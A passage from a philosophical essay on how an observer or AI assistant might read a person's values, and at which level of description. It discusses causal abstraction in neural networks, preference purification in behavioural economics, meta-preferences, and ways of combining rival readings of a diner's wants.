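An observer needs a larger model to treat the diner's liking for cake as a cause, one in which the liking can vary. Such a model might include how she learns and the strengths of her neural connections, which may store values if brains resemble the simulations of Battista and colleagues. A description of her momentary brain activity could then be perfectly closed and still leave out her values. The observer would also need the larger model to know whether she would still like cake next year.

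### When every algorithm fits

Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who study artificial neural networks can read and change every part of the system they study. Many use *causal abstraction* to test whether a network runs a given algorithm. They look for a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables under which changing the states has the same effect as making the matching change to the variables.

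Suppose an algorithm finds the missing name in a sentence where one of two people gives something to the other. It stores whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. In a typical test of the map, researchers run the network on one sentence, take the part of its internal state that supposedly stores the giver's position, and swap it in while the network processes another sentence. The map passes if the network then gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap. Its score is the share of swaps it passes.

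In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The test then can't distinguish between these algorithms, even though it checks what would happen under changes and not only what does happen. The two main assumptions are that each layer of the network keeps all the information about the input, and that for any required output, each layer has some state that produces it. The other three are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers, and that the network does perform the task.

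Roughly, a powerful enough map can run the algorithm itself, even if the network doesn't. It can recover the original sentence from the network's state, calculate the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and set the network to a state that produces that answer.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They tried to match the name-finding algorithm to language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task. With flexible maps, the algorithm still fitted untrained, randomly initialised models of every size perfectly, on sentences that the team had not used to train the maps. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training.

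Simpler maps gave more sensible results. *Linear* maps, which can rotate or reflect the space of internal states but not bend it, came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's ability. As training went on, simpler maps became sufficient, which suggests that training did put something like the algorithm into the network. The theorem also guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

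Restricting the maps therefore avoids the triviality, but it relies on an assumption about how networks store information. There is growing evidence that they store some of it non-linearly, so a linear map could miss something real. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Ku's search involves a similar trade-off between compression and how much an algorithm explains.

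The result matters for reading values because two algorithms with different preferences can produce the same outputs, as with the diner who loves cake and the one who only wants to seem to love it. With unrestricted maps, the results of swapping parts of the first diner's brain activity might support both algorithms. Brains are noisy and full of loops, unlike the networks in the theorem, so the proof does not carry over directly. But the danger Putnam's argument raised now affects a test that includes interventions, which were supposed to remove it.

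### What to measure in a brain

Experiments can address some of these questions. Suppose researchers record many neurons while a monkey chooses between two juices. They can measure how well the average firing rates predict the choice, then test whether adding the exact timing of the spikes improves the prediction. If the rates give 0.6 bits about the choice and adding the timing raises this to 0.75, a description using only rates is not self-contained. If the timing adds nothing, that is some evidence that the description is self-contained.

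The evidence would be weak without a lot of data. Twenty neurons that each fire or stay silent have about a million joint patterns, and a monkey may make only a few hundred choices in a day. Researchers could easily miss an important pattern because they saw it once or never. Recordings also cover only part of the brain. Rosas and colleagues warn that when part of a system is hidden, passing their test shows only that the level predicts itself as well as the available data allow. It does not guarantee what an intervention would do.

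Researchers could help settle the level by stimulating the same neurons in two ways that produced equal firing rates but different timing. If the monkey chose the same juice both times, the timing would fail List and Menzies's test and the rates might pass. The experiment would need control over individual cells, which the currents used by Ballesta and colleagues can't provide because they affect many mixed cells at once.

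These experiments could show how much detail matters for a choice, but finding a preference would take a different experiment. If some quantity in the diner's brain represents how much she likes cake, increasing it should make her choose cake more often over both fruit and soup, and pay more for it. The increase should not change her choice between fruit and soup, or her belief about what is on the counter. A quantity that passed this test on many menus would be a much better candidate for a preference than one that merely predicted her lunches. Armstrong's problem of labels would remain, since the same quantity might be her belief about how good cake tastes.

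More than one quantity could also pass the causal test. Weakening the diner's craving for cake might lead her to order fruit, and so might strengthening her wish to be someone who prefers fruit. Both would then be causes of what she orders, and an assistant ordering her lunch would still need to know which one to satisfy.

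## Can the person's own standards fix the level?

The assistant could let the diner decide the level. She has views about which of her wants count, and probably also about how other people should understand her. She might be happy for a friend to treat her liking for cake as part of who she is, but resent a researcher who attributed it to dopamine. One proposal is therefore to read people at the level they would want. The choice of level would then be normative, because it would depend on how an observer ought to treat the diner as well as on which descriptions of her are accurate.

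### "Better explanation for whom?"

The proposal came up in an online discussion of a talk that Ku gave in 2021. A commenter encouraged Ku to think of preferences as parts of a model of a human rather than as things in the human. Ku suspected the commenter of doubting that beliefs and desires really exist. Ku thinks that a physical state is a real belief or desire when it plays the right role.

The commenter asked what the right role was. A simple thermostat contains a metal spring that opens or closes a switch. Nobody can tell the thermostat's goal from the spring, because the goal depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Brains present the same problem. A superintelligence that first met a human hooked up to a pleasure machine might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first met humans in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that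 they value nutritious food or healthy babies, even though the brains would be much the same in both cases.

Ku replied that the states of the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory input, and that a brain's states come to refer to the outside world through the way the brain reasons. If the diner's brain makes more sense as reasoning about the cause of a certain sight and smell than about the sight and smell themselves, her thoughts are about the cake.

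The commenter then brought up Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that, like Nozick's Martians, predicts everything from physics and doesn't need to think about wants. So when Ku says one interpretation is a better explanation, the commenter asks, "better explanation for whom?" The commenter would want to tell the demon to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality".

Ku has a fair answer to the question as the commenter put it. The search criteria do not mention an observer, and the demon could work out which algorithm best satisfies them even if it had no use for the result. Wants could be real features of a brain that the demon does not need. But this does not explain why the demon should act on the algorithm those criteria select, when other criteria would select a different one. The commenter's request offers a reason, which is that the person would want it. Ku's design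 defers to people's own standards only after the search has chosen an algorithm, whereas the commenter wants those standards to influence the choice.

### Persons and their parts

Another argument would put values at the intentional level whatever the diner wanted. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett distinguished explanations of what people do and feel from *subpersonal* explanations, which deal with brains and nervous systems. Drayson's *Personal/subpersonal distinction* illustrates the difference with a person who prefers Mexican food and neurons that "prefer" a certain frequency.

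Hornsby (2000) argues in *Personal and sub-personal* that reasons can be found only at the personal level. If a woman gets on a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster, the explanation shows that getting on was sensible, given what she thought and wanted. Describing her nerve cells would not explain the same thing more deeply, because one cell's effect on another is neither sensible nor foolish. On this view, comparing wants to the pressure of a gas is misleading, because the movement of molecules does explain more deeply what the gas laws explain.

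Hornsby also argues that a bit of brain could not move a hand in the way a person does. It is too far from the hand to move it directly. To move it indirectly, it would have to know how the things it can move affect the hand, and bits of brain don't know this. A neuroscientist could reply that a bit of brain causes the movement without *doing* anything, much as a falling rock breaks a window. Hornsby could accept this, because her point is that agency disappears from the lower-level description. She agrees that neuroscience can explain how people come to have the abilities they use when they act.

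If valuing something means treating it as a reason, Hornsby's argument seems to fix the level. But Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, points out that Dennett's distinction does not itself imply this. Dennett wanted to defend psychologists who attributed mental states to parts of people. Philosophers of the "Pittsburgh school", such as John McDowell, turned his distinction into one between reasons and causes. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) likewise recommends keeping contested theories out of the definition.

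According to *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026), Dennett's own book supports several views. On pain, he agrees with Hornsby that moving to the nervous system changes the subject, but he disagrees with her about reasons. He writes that a reason is someone's real reason because an event with that content is among the causes of what they do.

The diner might have two good reasons to take the fruit: it is healthier, and her sister is watching. Her actual reason is the one that moved her, and she may be wrong about which one that was. So even if only whole persons have values, an observer may need evidence from inside the brain to find out what a person values.

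Hornsby's argument also leaves much of the choice open. It excludes ion channels, but it gives no reason to choose between the coarse and finer readings of the eight-state brain. Both describe a person who wants things, and they differ only on whether she wishes she preferred fruit.

### Scope neglect

Calling a choice biased may already rely on the person's own standards. *Scope neglect* is the tendency to give much the same answer regardless of the size of the problem. Suppose a donor would pay £50 to save 2,000 birds and £52 to save 200,000. If the donor wants to save as many birds as possible, this is a mistake, because it values each bird at 2.5 pence in the first case and about a fortieth of a penny in the second. But perhaps the donor wants the pleasure of having helped some birds, at a low price. That pleasure hardly grows with the number of birds, so both offers are reasonable.

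The second description fits the donor's behaviour better and makes the donor look more rational, so both prediction and charity favour it. Yet psychologists call scope neglect a bias, and most donors would probably agree if they saw the two offers side by side. Anyone who calls it a bias has already decided that the donor's values concern birds and that the pleasure is part of the machinery. Engineers make a similar decision about software. When a program departs from its published specification, they call the difference a bug, although the program is the more exact account of what the computer does.

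One suggestion is to use known biases to find the right level. An observer would try descriptions of varying detail and reject any so detailed that scope neglect and other recognised biases no longer appear as inconsistencies. This would exclude descriptions that excuse everything a person does by inventing a want to match. But the list of recognised biases comes from people's judgements about which of their own choices were mistakes, and a donor who really did give for the pleasure of it would not count scope neglect as a mistake. The method therefore relies on people's standards, but it may apply psychologists' standards to someone who does not share them.

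### The inner rational agent

Welfare economists face the same problem when people's choices depend on things that seem irrelevant. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose late in the afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. Economists usually measure people's welfare by how far their preferences are satisfied, but these people seem to have two different sets of preferences.

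Many behavioural economists respond by treating some choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that the method treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. No economist believes this literally, but the method assumes that removing a person's errors would leave consistent preferences, and psychology gives no reason to expect that. Psychologists can explain why a mug seems worth more to someone who is about to lose it, but their explanation does not show that $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

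Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but no limits on his attention, knowledge, intelligence or self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do, but that may not determine which is better overall. If it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination towards whichever is displayed more prominently. His choices could then depend on the display as much as Joe's do, so there would be no hidden preference for the economist to recover. Thoma (2020), discussing a book in which Sugden develops the argument, calls it a powerful critique.

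#### Savage corrects himself

People do sometimes use their own standards to repair their preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices between gambles, devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

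Savage preferred 1 to 2, and 4 to 3. Let *a* be the utility of $500,000 and *b* that of $2,500,000, with nothing worth 0. Under Savage's own theory of rational choice, the first preference requires

*a* > 0.1*b* + 0.89*a*, which means 0.11*a* > 0.1*b*

and the second requires 0.1*b* > 0.11*a*. He could not consistently have both, but the theory did not tell him which to give up.

He then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so only the other 11 matter. Each choice is then between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the certain sum, switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and felt that he had corrected an error.

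Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but deny that Savage's response was the only correct one. Someone who trusted their first reactions more than the theory could have kept both preferences. Savage's standards settled the matter for him because he was already committed to them, but they do not show that he had wanted gamble 3 all along.

#### Replies

Hausman answered that one can identify a mistake without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that he prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues, in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), describe a Joe whose regrets depend on where he is. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted having to eat the fruit if he had brought too little money for cake. One could ask Joe which setting better represents his true self,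 but his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a more developed reply. It defines purified preferences as those Joe would have if his attitudes were consistent with one another and otherwise as close as possible to his present ones, not as the output of a hidden process. If he intends to stay healthy, and believes that this requires fruit and that the choice is his, then consistency requires him to intend to take the fruit.

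This removes the inner agent. But Joe could also become consistent by giving up his intention to stay healthy, and the paper acknowledges that several consistent versions of a person may be equally close to the real one. It treats purified preferences as fallible evidence about welfare, which makes the ambiguity easier to tolerate. Reading values from a brain raises a further difficulty, because someone must first list Joe's attitudes, and the list depends on how finely they describe him.

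Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, would base the field on a quantitative version of Dennett's intentional stance. This also avoids the inner agent but, as with Dennett's version, two patterns can fit one person equally well.

### Reading the standards

A person's standards for how their values should be read are *meta-preferences*, and an observer has to read those too. The proposal is to choose the level of description that the diner's meta-preferences favour, but which meta-preferences she has may depend on the level.

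Consider two ways of reading her. The intentional reading uses what she believes and wants on reflection, and recommends fruit. The circuit reading uses the valence signal that Byrnes describes, which marks thoughts as good or bad, and recommends cake. Each reading can also include a view about how to read her. On the intentional reading, this is what she thinks when she considers the question. On the circuit reading, it is how her brain responds to the thought of someone going by her principles, compared with the thought of someone going by her gut feelings. There are four possibilities:

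| Level favoured by the intentional reading | Level favoured by the circuit reading | Readings that endorse themselves |
|---|---|---|
| intentional | intentional | intentional |
| circuit | circuit | circuit |
| intentional | circuit | both |
| circuit | intentional | neither |

In the first two cases, her standards pick out one level. In the third, she thinks on reflection that her considered opinions matter most, but her brain marks the thought of overruling a gut feeling as bad. An assistant could therefore follow her standards and order either food. If it starts with the intentional reading, it will find that she endorses that reading and order fruit. If it starts with the circuit reading, it will find that she endorses that one instead and order cake.

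The fourth case is a diner who thinks, on reflection, that she rationalises and that people should go by what she feels rather than by her explanations. But she feels disgust when she imagines people treating her as a bundle of cravings. An assistant that reads her values at the intentional level will therefore conclude that it should read them from her circuits instead, and one that starts with the circuits will conclude the opposite.

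Adding more levels doesn't remove the problem. With three levels, each of which can favour any of the three, there are 27 possible patterns, and only 12 have exactly one level that endorses itself. In 3 of those 12, the other two levels favour each other, so an assistant that started from either of them would alternate between them and never reach the one that endorses itself. These counts don't measure how common each pattern is in real people, who may mostly resemble the first row of the table.

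A defender could also object that the circuit reading should not count, because feeling disgust at an idea is different from having a standard, and a description of ion channels contains no opinions about interpretation. This is a good reason to expect most self-endorsing readings to be intentional. However, the objection favours descriptions that contain opinions, which is close to assuming the answer. It also does not help when both readings are intentional, since Joe at the mirror and Joe in the cafeteria could each endorse his own view of himself.

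In *Goodhart*, the last essay in the series *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner admits that the approach refers to itself but considers this acceptable. He has given up on a single true model of a person and thinks an AI should learn how people want it to model them. It could begin with a rough reading, use that to learn their meta-preferences, and then use those to revise the reading.

People get to know one another in much this way, and it often works. But in the third case the starting point decides the result, so whoever chooses the starting point also chooses the level. Starting from what people say on reflection is probably the most defensible choice, since they can at least dispute the result. That choice still has to be justified by something other than the meta-preferences it leads to.

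### Choosing the level by purpose

Perhaps no level is right for every purpose. A café owner deciding how much cake to bake needs only a summary of the customers' choices, while a doctor treating an addict needs to know about the circuits that produce the craving. Grüne-Yanoff (2022) similarly argues that how economists should interpret preferences depends on what they use them for. Behavioural welfare economists want to separate real preferences from errors of deliberation, so they need an *algorithmic* account of the mental processes behind a choice and cannot rely on what Grüne-Yanoff calls the algebraic level.

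The purpose can also justify a simplification. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor may reasonably *regularise* the answers, adjusting them to fit a consistent model, without claiming that the patient secretly had the adjusted preferences. Economists simplify in a similar way when they model unemployment as if every job seeker had one home, although some have two or none.

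This works well when the task is narrow. It helps less when an AI is to act on someone's values in general, because the AI's purpose is then to do what the person values, which is what the choice of level was supposed to determine. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow the standards appropriate to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. This would give AI systems narrower purposes. A good assistant would presumably order what the diner asked for, and perhaps remind her of what she said at breakfast. The level would then depend partly on the diner and partly on what other people had agreed an assistant should do.

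### Combining the levels

An assistant could instead keep several readings and combine them. Suppose each reading scores three dishes as follows:

| | Cake | Fruit | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit reading | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Intentional reading | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Sum | 14 | 16 | 3 |

Fruit has the higher total. But firing rates and considered opinions have no common unit, so someone could just as well double all the circuit scores. Cake would then have the higher total, 24 to 22.

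Adding another level can have the same effect. A cognitive reading might include the same craving as the circuit reading and score the dishes the same way. The sums would again be 24 and 22, although nothing about the diner had changed. Readings at different levels may describe the same want, whereas the votes in a family's choice of holiday come from different people. Adding the readings' scores therefore counts a want once for every level at which it appears.

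A more cautious rule is to act only on what all the readings agree about. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a similar rule for inconsistent choices, which respects preferences that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change and accepts ambiguity about the rest. For the diner, the cautious rule excludes soup but doesn't settle the choice between cake and fruit. It needs no common unit, and counting a want twice does no harm. But adding a reading can reduce the agreement and never increase it. If the assistant admitted the perverse reading, on which she dislikes everything she chooses, there might be no agreement left. Someone therefore has to decide which readings to admit. The diner's own standards are an obvious guide, although the assistant would have to read those as well.

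Steiner's approach is closer to this cautious rule than to adding up scores. In *Goodhart*, Steiner wants an AI to avoid pushing the world into unfamiliar states where different models of human preferences disagree, because the idea of human preferences breaks down there. A commenter replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. An AI that could act only where all the readings agreed might then have no permitted option, since even doing nothing would lead to an unfamiliar state.

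Where the readings disagree, the assistant can sometimes leave the choice to her. Sugden has proposed a criterion for economics based on respecting people's choices, whatever preferences lie behind them, and people might want others to respect their choices even when they know those choices depend on the setting. At lunch the assistant could book a table at a café that serves both cake and fruit. Leaving the choice to her would not help if she had lost her memory and the assistant had to decide where she should live.
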